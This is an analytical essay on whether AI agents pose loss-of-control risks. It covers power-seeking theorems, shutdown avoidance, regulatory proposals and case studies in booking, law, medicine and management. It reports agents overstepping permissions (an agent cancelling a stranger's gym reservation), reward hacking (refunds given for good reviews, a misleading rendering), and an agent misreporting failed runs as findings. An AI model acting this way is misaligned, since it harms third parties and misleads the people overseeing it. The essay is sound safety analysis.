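Bengio and colleagues give a broader account, in which an agent's danger depends on three conditions, each a matter of degree. *Intelligence* is knowledge and the ability to reason with it. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralysed, may be brilliant but have almost no affordances. *Goal-directedness* is a preference for some outcomes over others. A chess program has it because it favours winning. A program that estimates as accurately as possible whether a photograph contains a cat does not, but it acquires a slight preference if its makers penalise mistakes about cats twice as heavily as other mistakes.

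They hold that a system needs all three to pose the danger they describe, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Unlike people who blame superintelligence itself, they think a superintelligence without goals would be mostly safe, and they propose building a non-agentic one called Scientist AI.

The other two conditions are harder to remove than they seem. A system in a sealed computer can still influence the people who read its output, and internet access would greatly extend its reach, since a human executive can run an organisation entirely remotely. Narrowing a system's knowledge to one field works better, because a system that is expert only in reading medical scans has no skill at persuasion or hacking. But Bengio and colleagues warn that several narrow agents with complementary skills could collude, or that one might find a way to build a more capable successor.

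On this account, a distant goal can give a system a reason to seek control, and skill at long-term planning would help it succeed, because taking control from people would presumably be long and complicated. Early in 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems planned well only over fairly few steps, and that people beat them on software tasks of more than a few hours. That limit has since risen a good deal. This progress shows that systems are becoming more skilled at long tasks, but it is weaker evidence that they have distant goals, since a model may get better at such tasks without coming to care about anything beyond them.

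### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The worked example uses a single goal, and a sceptic could say its author picked a convenient one. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what most goals have in common. They used Markov decision processes, which are simple models of choice over time. The agent is always in one of a finite number of states, and each state carries a reward. Each action leads to another state, possibly by chance. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible.

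They measure the power of a state by how well an agent starting there could do on average across many different reward functions:

POWER(s, g) = ((1 − g) / g) · E[V*(s, g) − R(s)]

V* is the highest total discounted reward the agent can expect from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E is the average over reward functions. The fraction in front puts the result on the same scale as one step's reward. Suppose the reward of every state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

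The proof works by swapping rewards between states. Suppose a machine can end up switched off or settle into any of three working states, and maximises only its long-run average reward. If a goal favours being off, swapping the reward for "off" with the reward for a working state produces a goal that favours staying on. Of all the ways to assign four different rewards to the four outcomes, only a quarter give "off" the highest reward. With a thousand working states, the share falls to one in 1,001. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this and conclude that agents maximising average reward tend to avoid shutdown in many environments where shutdown is possible.

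Average reward corresponds to a discount factor of g = 1, an unlimited planning horizon. For g close to 1, Turner and colleagues conjecture but don't prove that optimal agents will also tend to gather resources at others' expense. Another of their results, about keeping options open, holds for every g but requires symmetries that few environments have. At g = 0, an agent considers only the next state's reward, so later options are worth nothing to it. The mathematics therefore supports the claim that a long horizon matters, most firmly when the horizon is unlimited.

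Turner and colleagues make strong assumptions, including a finite environment, an agent that sees all of it, and an optimal policy, which trained systems rarely have. They say in a footnote that they take reward functions to describe a trained agent's goals, which is roughly true of a chess program rewarded for winning but untrue in other cases. They also give every rearrangement of rewards equal weight, although designers usually try to choose good rewards. They state that they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power.

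More power also doesn't always mean a better choice. In one of their examples, the first of two routes gives access to three final states and the second to only two, so the first has more power (3/4 against 2/3). But the second route is better for two-thirds of goals, because the first is a detour.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, removed the assumption of optimality. The newer theorems instead require a decision-maker to be retargetable, meaning roughly that changing its goal can redirect it from one outcome to another. Turner and Tadepalli show that this holds for any procedure that chooses by the expected utility of outcomes, and for a range of less rational ones. This answers the objection that no real agent is optimal, but the theorems still rely on counting goals, the focus of most of the philosophical criticism.

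### How much follows from counting goals

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow asks which choices a superintelligent agent with randomly drawn desires would probably make. He finds that the agent is biased toward choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and give it more choices later. He finds no general bias toward the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and he thinks the biases he does find only weakly support a forecast of catastrophe.

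A plan can remain unlikely even when an agent is strongly biased toward it. If an agent has a million possible plans and a bias makes one of them fifty times likelier than each of the others, the chance that it picks that plan is still only about one in 20,000. A defender of the view can reply that a great many plans involve taking control, and that Turner's results compare sets of outcomes for this reason. Whether the set of power-seeking plans is large depends on the environment, and nobody has counted them for the real world.

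Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that theorems of this kind do not give enough reason to think AI will soon threaten humanity's existence. One problem is that power in the technical sense differs from power over people. When the Lisbon agent buys a refundable fare, it seeks power under the formula because it keeps its options open, but nobody is worse off. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand when an agent that seeks power will tend to disempower others.

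Christian Tarsney's conclusion in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025) is more mixed. He accepts that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that it predicts much, because we often can't tell which options give an agent more power without knowing what it wants. For example, an agent with a large budget and no email access may be more powerful for one job, and an agent with full email access and no budget for another. Tarsney makes an exception for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, since that would serve almost any goal. This exception supports part of the superintelligence view, because only a very capable or very well-placed agent has that chance.

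All of these arguments treat the agent's goal as if it were picked at random. Companies try to instil goals that people approve of, which makes counting possible goals too pessimistic. But they also select agents that persist through obstacles and finish long jobs, which raises the risk, because more money, more access and fewer interruptions help most with that kind of work. How an agent was trained is probably a better guide to what it will do than the number of possible goals.

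### Goals that end

Richard Ngo makes a simpler objection in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). He argues that goals lead an agent to seek influence only when they are large enough in scale to benefit from it. Someone who wants a coffee could raise the odds of getting one by ordering ten, but hardly anyone does. People want a coffee without trying to make getting one as certain as possible, and they would give up if it required world peace. Ngo suspects that trained systems may resemble people in this respect. If developers reward a model for solving mathematics problems and it never has a chance to acquire more computers during training, it may learn the goal of solving problems by thinking about them.

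The arithmetic supports him for short jobs. If the agent from the worked example does not discount the future and its job ends after 10 steps, leaving things alone is worth 9.6 and securing itself is worth 4.8. Securing itself becomes worthwhile only when the job lasts at least 40 steps. So even a perfectly patient agent can have no reason to resist if its job is short compared with the time resistance takes.

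It is less clear that the goal will end when the job does. The traveller's trip ends when she gets home, but a developer who trains an agent on thousands of trips might produce one that aims for a good record over all future trips, a goal with no last step. Customers will also want agents for inherently long jobs, such as running a business. Bostrom's agent with its 32 paperclips raises a separate worry, because it maximises its certainty of success. Ngo would answer, correctly, that an agent need not treat its goal that way. But whether training produces agents that do is an empirical question, which neither he nor Bostrom could settle by argument.

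### Are language agents safer than reward-maximisers?

Agents built on language models differ from the ones in the theorems, and the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023) that the difference makes them safer. A language agent writes its goal and plans in ordinary language. The Lisbon agent's notes might contain the line "get her to the conference for under 900 euros". Nobody has to translate that goal into a reward function and risk getting it wrong, and the agent doesn't have to infer it from training, as the agent in the coin game did. A person can also read the plan before the agent acts.

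Cohen agrees with part of this. In the interview, he said that a system that purely imitates people is much safer than a reinforcement learner, because its actions will be about as effective as a person's however much computation it does. But he called existing language models an "unholy hybrid", since developers start with imitation and then train the model further with rewards. He thought the reward-based part was still weak in 2024. Companies have since relied more on rewards to improve reasoning and tool use, so the argument from imitation applies less well to current agents than to those of 2023.

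Bengio and colleagues, Cohen among them, are warier of imitation itself. Human writing is full of people who lie, cling to life and seek power, and a model trained on it can reproduce any of these behaviours if the context suggests such a character. An imitator may also exceed human level, since it can draw on more knowledge than any one person has and run in many copies. When developers train the model further by rewarding answers for how evaluators react, they favour answers that influence people over answers that simply inform them, according to *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a paper from Bengio's organisation LawZero.

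A goal written in plain words is an improvement over a bare number and makes many mistakes easier to catch. But it guarantees safety only if the written goal is what drives the agent. The model that reads "get her to the conference" also has tendencies from training that don't appear in the notes.

### Banning the planners or limiting the length of their runs

Cohen and colleagues propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. They don't expect tests to work, so regulators would presume that a planner is dangerously capable, even if it hasn't failed a test, when its developer used enough resources in training that it might have the dangerous abilities. Cohen suggested in the interview that the law could exempt systems trained with less than some amount of computation, along with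 systems that only imitate people. He admitted that the rule would also cover some harmless systems, and said that governments should relax it once researchers know how to make such agents safe.

It is hard to decide which systems the definition covers. It fits a reinforcement learner trained for long-run reward, but it fits a language agent less neatly. No one designed the underlying model to choose plans by their long-term results, but a scaffold and a sentence of instructions can make it act as if it had been designed that way. Excluding language agents would leave out most of the agents now on sale, while including them would extend the definition to any capable model that a customer could run in a loop.

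Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, objects to measuring danger by training computation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold misses the computation that newer agents do while working on a task, which gives them much of their ability. That computation is also hard to count, because an agent can store its results and reuse them, several copies can work on one problem, and an agent that keeps learning has no clear boundary between training and use.

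Osogami, of IBM Research in Tokyo, would regulate the number of actions an agent may take in a row without a human. He reasons that developers can screen out harmful single actions and that a few actions together are not much riskier, but that nobody can be sure a sequence of thousands or millions of actions is safe when an agent has optimised it. In the simplest version of his rule, regulators allow sequences of up to T actions once they know that sequences of up to T − 1 carry very low risk. An inspector can count actions without describing the whole world, which gives the rule a practical advantage over older safety measures that depend on the state of the agent's surroundings.

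In the worked example, the agent needs five steps to make itself unstoppable, so a rule requiring approval after every four would give a person the chance to stop it. The person would still have to recognise what the four steps were leading to. Approvals can become routine, and one "action" may start a program that does a thousand things. Judging risk by the number of steps also makes the Lisbon agent's hundreds of harmless fare checks seem riskier than a single bank transfer that empties an account. The step from T − 1 to T brings back the problem with tests, since an agent with a distant goal could behave well at every permitted length until it reached one that was long enough. Osogami himself notes that an agent might stay harmless until a date it had fixed in advance.

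His rule shortens the time an agent acts alone but not its planning horizon, because an agent that keeps notes can pursue the same goal from one approval to the next. Cohen's ban targets the horizon directly, but a regulator can't determine a finished system's planning horizon by inspecting it, although they can count its actions.

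## The view that ordinary agents already do harm in booking, legal, medical and managerial work

Limiting how many actions an agent may take alone makes sense even if the agent has no distant goal, because any of those actions can hurt someone. People who study agents in everyday work start from that premise and think that harm grows with the control people give an agent, and that even an agent of modest ability can do damage once it has a payment card, access to a court's filing system or the authority to renew prescriptions.

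Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, make the case most directly in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They conclude that the more control a user cedes to an agent, the more risks to people arise. Two years earlier, Chan and colleagues had argued that harm from agency differs from harm caused by bugs. A system with a bug fails to do what its designers built it to do, while an agent can do exactly what its designers measured and still hurt people because the measure or the instructions left something out.

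### Control and risk

Mitchell and colleagues sort systems into five levels, according to how much the model determines what the program does. Applied to the Lisbon trip, the levels look like this:

| Level | What the model determines | On the Lisbon trip |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Summarises a list of fares |
| Router | Which of several prepared paths the program takes | Sends a cancelled flight to "rebook" or "refund" |
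| Tool call | Which prepared tool to run, and with what inputs | Searches for flights on dates it has picked |
| Multi-step agent | Which tools to run, in what order and for how long | Buys a new flight, then moves the hotel booking |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Writes its own program to deal with the airline's system |

At the first four levels, developers control which code the system can reach, so they can, for example, block messages to outsiders. A fully autonomous agent can write code that gets around the block. Mitchell and colleagues oppose building such agents and prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control.

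To reach that conclusion, they collected descriptions of agents from product pages, industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They identified the values invoked in these descriptions, such as accuracy, efficiency and privacy, and judged how increasing autonomy would affect each one. In their assessment, privacy, safety and security get steadily worse. Efficiency could go either way, since an agent that handles more steps saves more time when it works and leaves more to fix when it doesn't. Accuracy suffers because errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never repairs a mistake, it completes a 20-step job correctly 82% of the time and a 200-step job only 13% of the time. Real agents do catch some of their own mistakes, so the true decline is less steep.

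These are reasoned judgements rather than measurements of how often people get hurt at each level. The paper finds "no clear benefit" from full autonomy, which is hard to reconcile with its observation that agents become more helpful at every level. It is also partly out of date. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that technology companies were holding back agents that could make purchases on their own, but OpenAI's Dots now do this. Coding agents routinely write and run new code, so a ban on the top level would cover many products already on sale, unless their constraints were tight enough to count as human control.

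The historical example for this view is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before officers compared the separate warning systems and found the error. The computers were neither intelligent nor agentic, so the example supports the claim that delegation can be dangerous at any level of ability. It also shows that a human check needs an independent source of information. The officers had other instruments to consult, whereas a traveller who approves a booking based only on the agent's own summary has nothing to compare it with.

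### How a routine task leads to harm

People leave obvious limits out of their instructions. The traveller never told her agent not to cancel another passenger's seat, because a human assistant would not need to be told. She could not list every such rule, and trying to would defeat the purpose of using an agent. Chan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a system trained to score highly in *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game. The system left the course and circled endlessly, earning a high score without finishing the race. They warn that such reward hacking could have extremely bad results in finance, health care or law.

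An agent's actions also take effect before anyone looks at them. A rough formula for the expected harm is

H = n · p · (1 − r) · c

where n is the number of actions, p the chance that an action is harmful, r the chance that someone catches it in time and c the average damage. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 suggestions, 2% of them are bad, and the traveller spots nine out of ten bad ones. On average, 0.2 bad suggestions get through. If an agent acts on the same 100 decisions with no review, two get through, which is ten times as many from the same model. A better model lowers p, but its owner may respond by checking less. If p falls by half and checking stops, one bad action still gets through, five times as many as before. Mitchell and colleagues describe the psychology behind this: people are more likely to trust a system wrongly when it is right most of the time.

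One model can repeat an error across many users. If 10,000 human assistants each have a 1% chance of misreading a refund rule, about 100 of them will get it wrong. If 10,000 customers rely on the same model, there might be a 1% chance that all of them get the wrong answer at once. The average number of errors is the same, but an error that would be trivial for one customer can be a disaster when it affects all 10,000. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) applies the same reasoning to loopholes, which billions of agents could soon be exploiting wherever they find them.

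The harm from repetition is sometimes gradual and hard to trace. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher housing costs across the United States, though no single recommendation would have looked important. They also discuss recommendation systems trained for long-run engagement, which have an incentive to change what users want because some users are easier to keep engaged than others. This incentive depends on the planning horizon, since a system that optimised only for the next click would gain nothing by changing a user's tastes for next month. They acknowledge that the evidence on social media's wider harms is mixed.

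Finally, an agent can harm people who never agreed to its use. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, used the agent program OpenClaw to send himself a news digest each morning. After he gave it access to his iMessage account, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). Boyd blamed hastily assembled software. The agent appears to have had no reason to send so many messages, so this was a malfunction made worse by excessive permissions. Boyd's contacts had no say in whether he gave the agent access, though he could revoke it.

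### Booking: a stranger loses a place

The best-known case of harm from a booking agent happened in Melbourne in April 2026 and became public in August. Andrew Bird, who runs a company that makes documents with AI, wanted a place in a Pilates class that was often full. He used OpenClaw, which lets people instruct a language model over WhatsApp, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. He had already used it to manage his email and calendar and to book restaurants.

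The agent booked Bird into classes months ahead, further than the gym's rules allowed. Bird was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him up. It replied that it had cancelled the reservation of the person in first place, which moved Bird to third. SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a reprint of a BBC report, gives this order of events. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, however, the original ABC News story says that the agent removed the person before Bird asked, while testing what it could do.

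Bird told the agent to reverse the cancellation, but it couldn't. The Next Web explains that the gym's software checked a user's identity when someone made a reservation or joined a waiting list, but not when someone cancelled, so the agent could take a stranger off the list but couldn't put them back. The stranger would have had to rejoin at the end, and apparently nobody told them what had happened. Bird had the agent draft a report of the flaw to the software supplier, and this time it waited for his approval before sending.

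The evidence for this is mainly Bird's account and the agent's messages to him. He has deleted his blog post about it and declined to speak to the BBC, and the booking company told ABC News that it does not discuss specific security matters.

If the account is accurate, the agent caused harm by pursuing its goal. Finding the flaw took skill, so incompetence doesn't explain the harm, although a competent human assistant would have known not to test a cancellation on a real person's place. The Australian Signals Directorate, which advises the public on cyber security, treats the case as specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves the objective but conflicts with what the user intended (ASD, 2026). The security researcher Florian Roth put more of the blame on Bird, because he asked to jump the queue when the gym offered no legitimate way to do so. That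 would explain why the agent looked for a loophole, but asking "can you move me up?" is very different from telling the agent to remove someone.

Excessive permissions also contributed, though Bird had not granted them. He gave the agent access to his own account, but the gym's software let any account cancel anyone's place. That flaw may have mattered little for years because few customers would look for it just to get into a Pilates class. Bill Simpson-Young, who heads the Gradient Institute, an Australian AI safety organisation, told ABC News that the internet runs on software full of holes, and that this no longer works when capable agents operate at scale and speed.

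Stuart Russell told PBS that agents may "go rogue" when they take actions that the original instructions did not explicitly set out. That definition is too broad to be much use as a test, because it also covers the Lisbon agent picking a new airline on Saturday night, which is what the traveller wants. The airline booking differs from the waiting-list case because the airline agreed to sell the seat, while the person on the list never agreed to give anything up.

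TechRadar journalist Graham Barlow now ends his prompts by telling the agent to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to ask before doing anything irreversible. This probably helps, but it relies on the agent to recognise which actions are irreversible. Bird's agent did not check first, and acknowledged only afterwards that it should have tested the cancellation before making it for real, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* (2026).

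The episode took an evening, and Bird exchanged messages with the agent throughout, so the harm did not require a long horizon. Longer unsupervised runs would still make such cases more likely, because an agent left to watch for openings for a week will use more websites, make more attempts and run into more missing checks. Its owner may also not learn of a cancellation until the class is over.

Booking agents also make ordinary mistakes. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task in simulations. The model is meant to fill in online forms and organise calendars, and at that score it could easily enter a wrong date or make a duplicate booking.

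### Legal work: invented precedents

In law, the best-documented harm so far comes from error. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. The lawyers had filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, it answered yes. Many courts have since dealt with similar filings, and a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed hundreds of their rulings by the end of 2025.

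A language model can produce a plausible name, court and date for a case that doesn't exist, and it can make the same kind of error when asked to confirm its answer, so these inventions are not evidence that the model was pursuing a goal of its own. ChatGPT also wasn't acting as an agent in *Mata*. A lawyer signed the brief, and anyone who looked up the citations would have found the problem. The case therefore shows the harm that unreliable output does when people fail to check it. If an agent were allowed to file documents by itself, people would lose their last chance to check them before filing.

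Such errors also burden the opposing side, whose lawyers have to search for the cited decisions and then persuade the court that they don't exist. Proponents of the superintelligence view point out that a judge can reject the brief, but doing so takes time away from other litigants who are waiting.

More recent tests require agents to complete whole legal assignments. In Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a benchmark of legal work, the model receives a detailed brief and must find the relevant facts across several documents and produce work that meets every requirement. Any material factual error, including an invented citation, reduces the assignment's score on the main measure to zero. This rule is sensible for law because correct citations do not make up for a false one.

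IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra passed at more than twice the rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at about a sixth of the cost. That is rapid progress for a general-purpose model, but the ratio is of limited help to a law firm without the pass rates themselves. If the rate doubled from 10% to 20%, a partner would still have to redo most of the work, but if it doubled from 40% to 80%, the partner could delegate a good deal of it.

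Long assignments are risky in legal work because the steps depend on one another and some of them bind the client. An agent handling a contract dispute might overlook an amendment on the first day, then base its research, letters and draft pleading on the wrong version of the contract. A lawyer who reads only the finished pleading would see a well-organised argument with real citations and have no particular reason to check for an amendment. If the agent has already conceded a point in a letter or sent the other side a confidential document, correcting the pleading will not undo that.

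Goal pursuit could also cause harm in legal work. If a firm rewarded an agent for closing cases quickly, the agent might accept poor settlements, which is the sort of reward hacking that Chan and colleagues had in mind. That harm is still a prediction, whereas the invented citations are documented. They resulted from the incompetence of both the model and the lawyers who relied on it. Permissions become a serious cause of harm only once agents can file, send and settle without a lawyer.

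### Medicine: from advice to prescriptions

Medical AI has mostly advised people who then make the decision, but in January 2026 Utah began a pilot that lets an AI system from Doctronic renew prescriptions. The system checks the patient's prescription history, asks the questions a doctor would ask and can send the renewal to a pharmacy without a doctor's approval. If it finds a problem, it refers the patient to a doctor.

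The system's permissions are narrow. It can continue an existing prescription but not start a new treatment. The programme began with about 190 common drugs and excluded pain medicines, ADHD drugs and injectables. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system acted alone. Doctronic told the state that the system's treatment plans had matched those of doctors in all but four of 500 urgent-care cases (99.2%).

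The review is a safeguard, but 250 cases can't rule out a rare error. Even if the doctors found no mistakes in a class of drugs, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Over 100,000 renewals, that would be up to about 1,200 mistakes. The 99.2% figure is even less informative about renewals, because it comes from diagnosing new complaints in urgent care, which is a different job.

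High agreement with doctors can also hide the most important failures, because most patients who ask for a prescription renewal should get one. If one request in a hundred should be refused, a system that approved everything would agree with a careful doctor 99% of the time and fail every patient who needed a refusal. Such a patient may have become pregnant, lost kidney function, or started an interacting drug prescribed by another doctor. A useful test would report how often the system catches these cases.

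Renewing a prescription once is a short task, but repeated renewals make it a long one. A patient might get the same tablets for years without seeing anyone who notices that her condition has changed. Mitchell and colleagues warn that actions which seem safe individually could combine in harmful ways. For example, two prescriptions might each be sensible but interact harmfully.

The pilot shows that a government will let AI act in medicine, but not that patients have come to harm. Harm in such a programme would most likely come from incompetence, especially failure to recognise an exception. Goal pursuit would become a concern if a company trained the system to maximise completed renewals, since every refusal would then count against it. Utah's limits would prevent some of the harm in either case, because the system is not authorised to prescribe opioids, regardless of its confidence or reasoning.

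A medical algorithm can do a lot of harm with hardly any agency. A 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues, cited by Chan and colleagues, examined an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted a patient's future cost and treated it as a measure of need. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

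The algorithm predicted cost reasonably well, but its designers had given it the wrong thing to predict, and the error affected patients across many hospitals. It could not make plans, use tools or look for loopholes. This supports the claim that serious harm requires little intelligence. It is also a problem for the view that agency is the main cause of harm, because the algorithm had so little of it. Chan and colleagues accept that automated decision-making without much agency already does many of the same kinds of harm as more agentic systems, but they worry that these systems will do it with less human involvement and in ways that are harder to foresee.

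### Management: money, staff and standards

A manager has more discretion than a booking assistant. Managers decide what to buy, how much to charge, whether a customer deserves a refund and when work is good enough. Their mistakes affect employees and customers, and many become visible only when the accounts arrive.

Anthropic tested this on a small scale in Project Vend, run with the testing company Andon Labs in the spring of 2025. Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers in the company's chat system, while people restocked the shelves. The shop lost money. Claudius sold metal cubes at a loss, gave discounts when customers pressed for them, and for a time told people to pay into an account that did not exist. When a customer offered $100 for a $15 pack of soft drinks,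 it replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

Most of this was incompetence, but Claudius may have given the discounts because developers train models like Claude to be helpful to the person they are talking to. A shopkeeper has to refuse customers fairly often. Claudius worked for the business but talked all day to customers who wanted cheaper snacks. A human manager faces the same pressure and usually gets some practice at resisting it.

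Anthropic described a second phase in December 2025, with newer models, better tools and another AI as chief executive. The shop mostly stopped losing money. But Claudius, the AI shopkeeper, and its AI superior were willing to agree to a contract for later delivery of onions at a fixed price, until someone told them about a 1958 American law against onion futures. Claudius also offered to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage. People stopped both plans before they could do harm. The onion contract suggests that an AI supervisor adds little protection when it has the same gaps in knowledge as the agent it supervises.

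A case that IBM described to CNBC in early 2026 looks more like goal pursuit. A customer persuaded an automated service agent to give a refund against company policy, then posted a good review. The agent began giving more such refunds, apparently to get more good reviews. The account is second-hand and does not name the company, so it is weak evidence about how often such things happen. If it is correct, the agent was getting better at earning good reviews, which the company had never asked it to maximise. The agent also had too much authority, and a limit on refunds would have kept the loss small whatever its goal.

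Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own office work. In the October 2026 round, six models did 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

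When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Nothing suggests that it gained by this or was trying to mislead anyone. But a manager who read only the conclusion might have cancelled a project or chosen the wrong supplier because of a faulty setting.

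The conclusion was the same in November, with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met Epoch's employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. So a high place on such an index doesn't mean a company can leave an agent to work unsupervised.

These results come from one organisation with a small set of tasks and staff who know exactly what they want. Agents are also improving. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Gains have been faster on the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on 240 paid freelance projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the best agent's share of projects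 done to professional quality rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months.

A failed test harms nobody while a person is there to reject the work. The risk comes when a company removes that person, and another AI system is not yet a good replacement. The Remote Labor Index tried using AI judges, which ranked the models in the right order but rated GPT-5.5 almost three times too highly. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a building, although its 3D model was flawed. To catch this, a judge had to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect the geometry, which current agents are particularly bad at. The picture may have been a shortcut to a better rating, which would make it a form of goal pursuit, but most of the other managerial failures came from poor judgement.

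### Would more capable agents do less harm?

Better models should reduce the harm that comes from incompetence. They will invent fewer citations and set up fewer broken experiments, and they may already run shops better. But greater capability can also cause harm, as in the gym case, where a weaker agent would probably have reported that the class was full and left the stranger on the waiting list. Chan and colleagues cite research in which reward hacking increased abruptly in larger models, or models trained for longer, because a more capable model is better at finding ways to score that its designers did not foresee.

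Agents can do harm at any level of intelligence, as this view holds, but their intelligence affects what kind of harm to expect. Limiting what an agent can control helps against both clumsy and clever agents. If the gym's software had let members cancel only their own reservations, it would have protected the stranger from an agent that clicked the wrong name as well as from one that found the flaw.

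All of these cases are compatible with the view that the danger begins with superintelligence. A person lost a place in an exercise class, two lawyers and their firm paid a fine, and a shop lost a few hundred dollars. Bird himself said it was "not the end of the world". People noticed these problems and dealt with most of them, as someone who holds that view would expect with weak systems.

Chan and colleagues reply that the worst ordinary harms are those nobody notices in time. Higher rents and unfair access to medical care accumulate over years and affect many people before anyone traces them to an algorithm. Mitchell and colleagues add that severity depends on what a system is connected to, citing autonomous surgeons and missile systems, where a mediocre agent's mistake could kill people. Both replies show that ordinary agents can do very serious harm, but not that people would be unable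 to switch them off, which is the outcome the superintelligence view is about.

Chan and colleagues see a possible connection between the two. They cite an experiment in which further training with reinforcement learning made a language model more likely to express goals such as gaining wealth and persuading its operator not to shut it off. They add that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it, and none of the cases in booking, law, medicine or management involves an agent that resisted being stopped.

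Mitchell and colleagues say that people should stay in control even of AGI, and that nobody should develop it with full autonomy. ASD similarly advises using today's agents for low-risk tasks, avoiding giving them broad access, and having a person review and approve what they do. But a traveller who reviews every fare search saves very little time. It would be more practical to base the need for approval on what an action does. An agent could search for fares without asking, but it should need permission to spend a large sum, do anything it can't reverse, or change something that belongs to another person.

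Chan and colleagues suggest a broader rule, under which governments could forbid systems above a certain threshold of agency in fields such as energy, finance, health care, criminal justice and the military. That would put the strictest limits where mistakes do the most harm, but the field an agent works in is only a rough guide to the harm it can do. Depending on the threshold, the rule might have stopped Utah's programme despite its short list of drugs and its medical review, and it would not have applied to the gym agent.

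## The view that many agents together could displace human decision-making

Some researchers worry that millions of agents could each do an acceptable job and together take over so many decisions that people would no longer direct the economy or the state. None of the agents would need to be superintelligent or to seek power. People can lose control of something even if no AI gains control of it, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). Limits on what one agent may do are meant to stop an agent from doing something it shouldn't, so they may not prevent this kind of loss.

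### Getting what can be measured

The best-known early account is *What failure looks like* (2019) by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. He notes that trial and error works well on goals that are easy to measure over a short time. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and keep whichever works. It is much harder to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help worked. Machine learning lets organisations try far more strategies, so it helps more with persuading Bob than with informing him.

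Institutions already depend on measures that only roughly match what people want from them. A police force told to reduce reported crime might prevent crime, but it might also discourage people from reporting it, and a more capable force would be better at both. Christiano expects people to notice such problems and correct the measures for a while, until the corrections become too complicated for people to work out. They would then hand that job to AI too, and would again have to judge the AI by something measurable. People really would be getting richer for a time, so even experts might disagree about whether anything was wrong.

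The second half of his account adds systems that seek influence, which training might produce by accident. Like Bostrom's pi-calculating machine, they would cooperate only while doing so benefited them. That would change once people depended on AI so heavily that they could not recover if many systems failed together. A war or a serious cyberattack might then set off a chain of failures.

Both halves of Christiano's account concern systems that understand the world in detail and adapt their behaviour to reach goals. Some readers took the first half to be about narrow software such as a social media feed, but he later explained that he had not meant this. His account therefore does not show that AI without agency is dangerous. He also thinks the slow failure could end abruptly. His account differs from the superintelligence view mainly in having no single dominant system.

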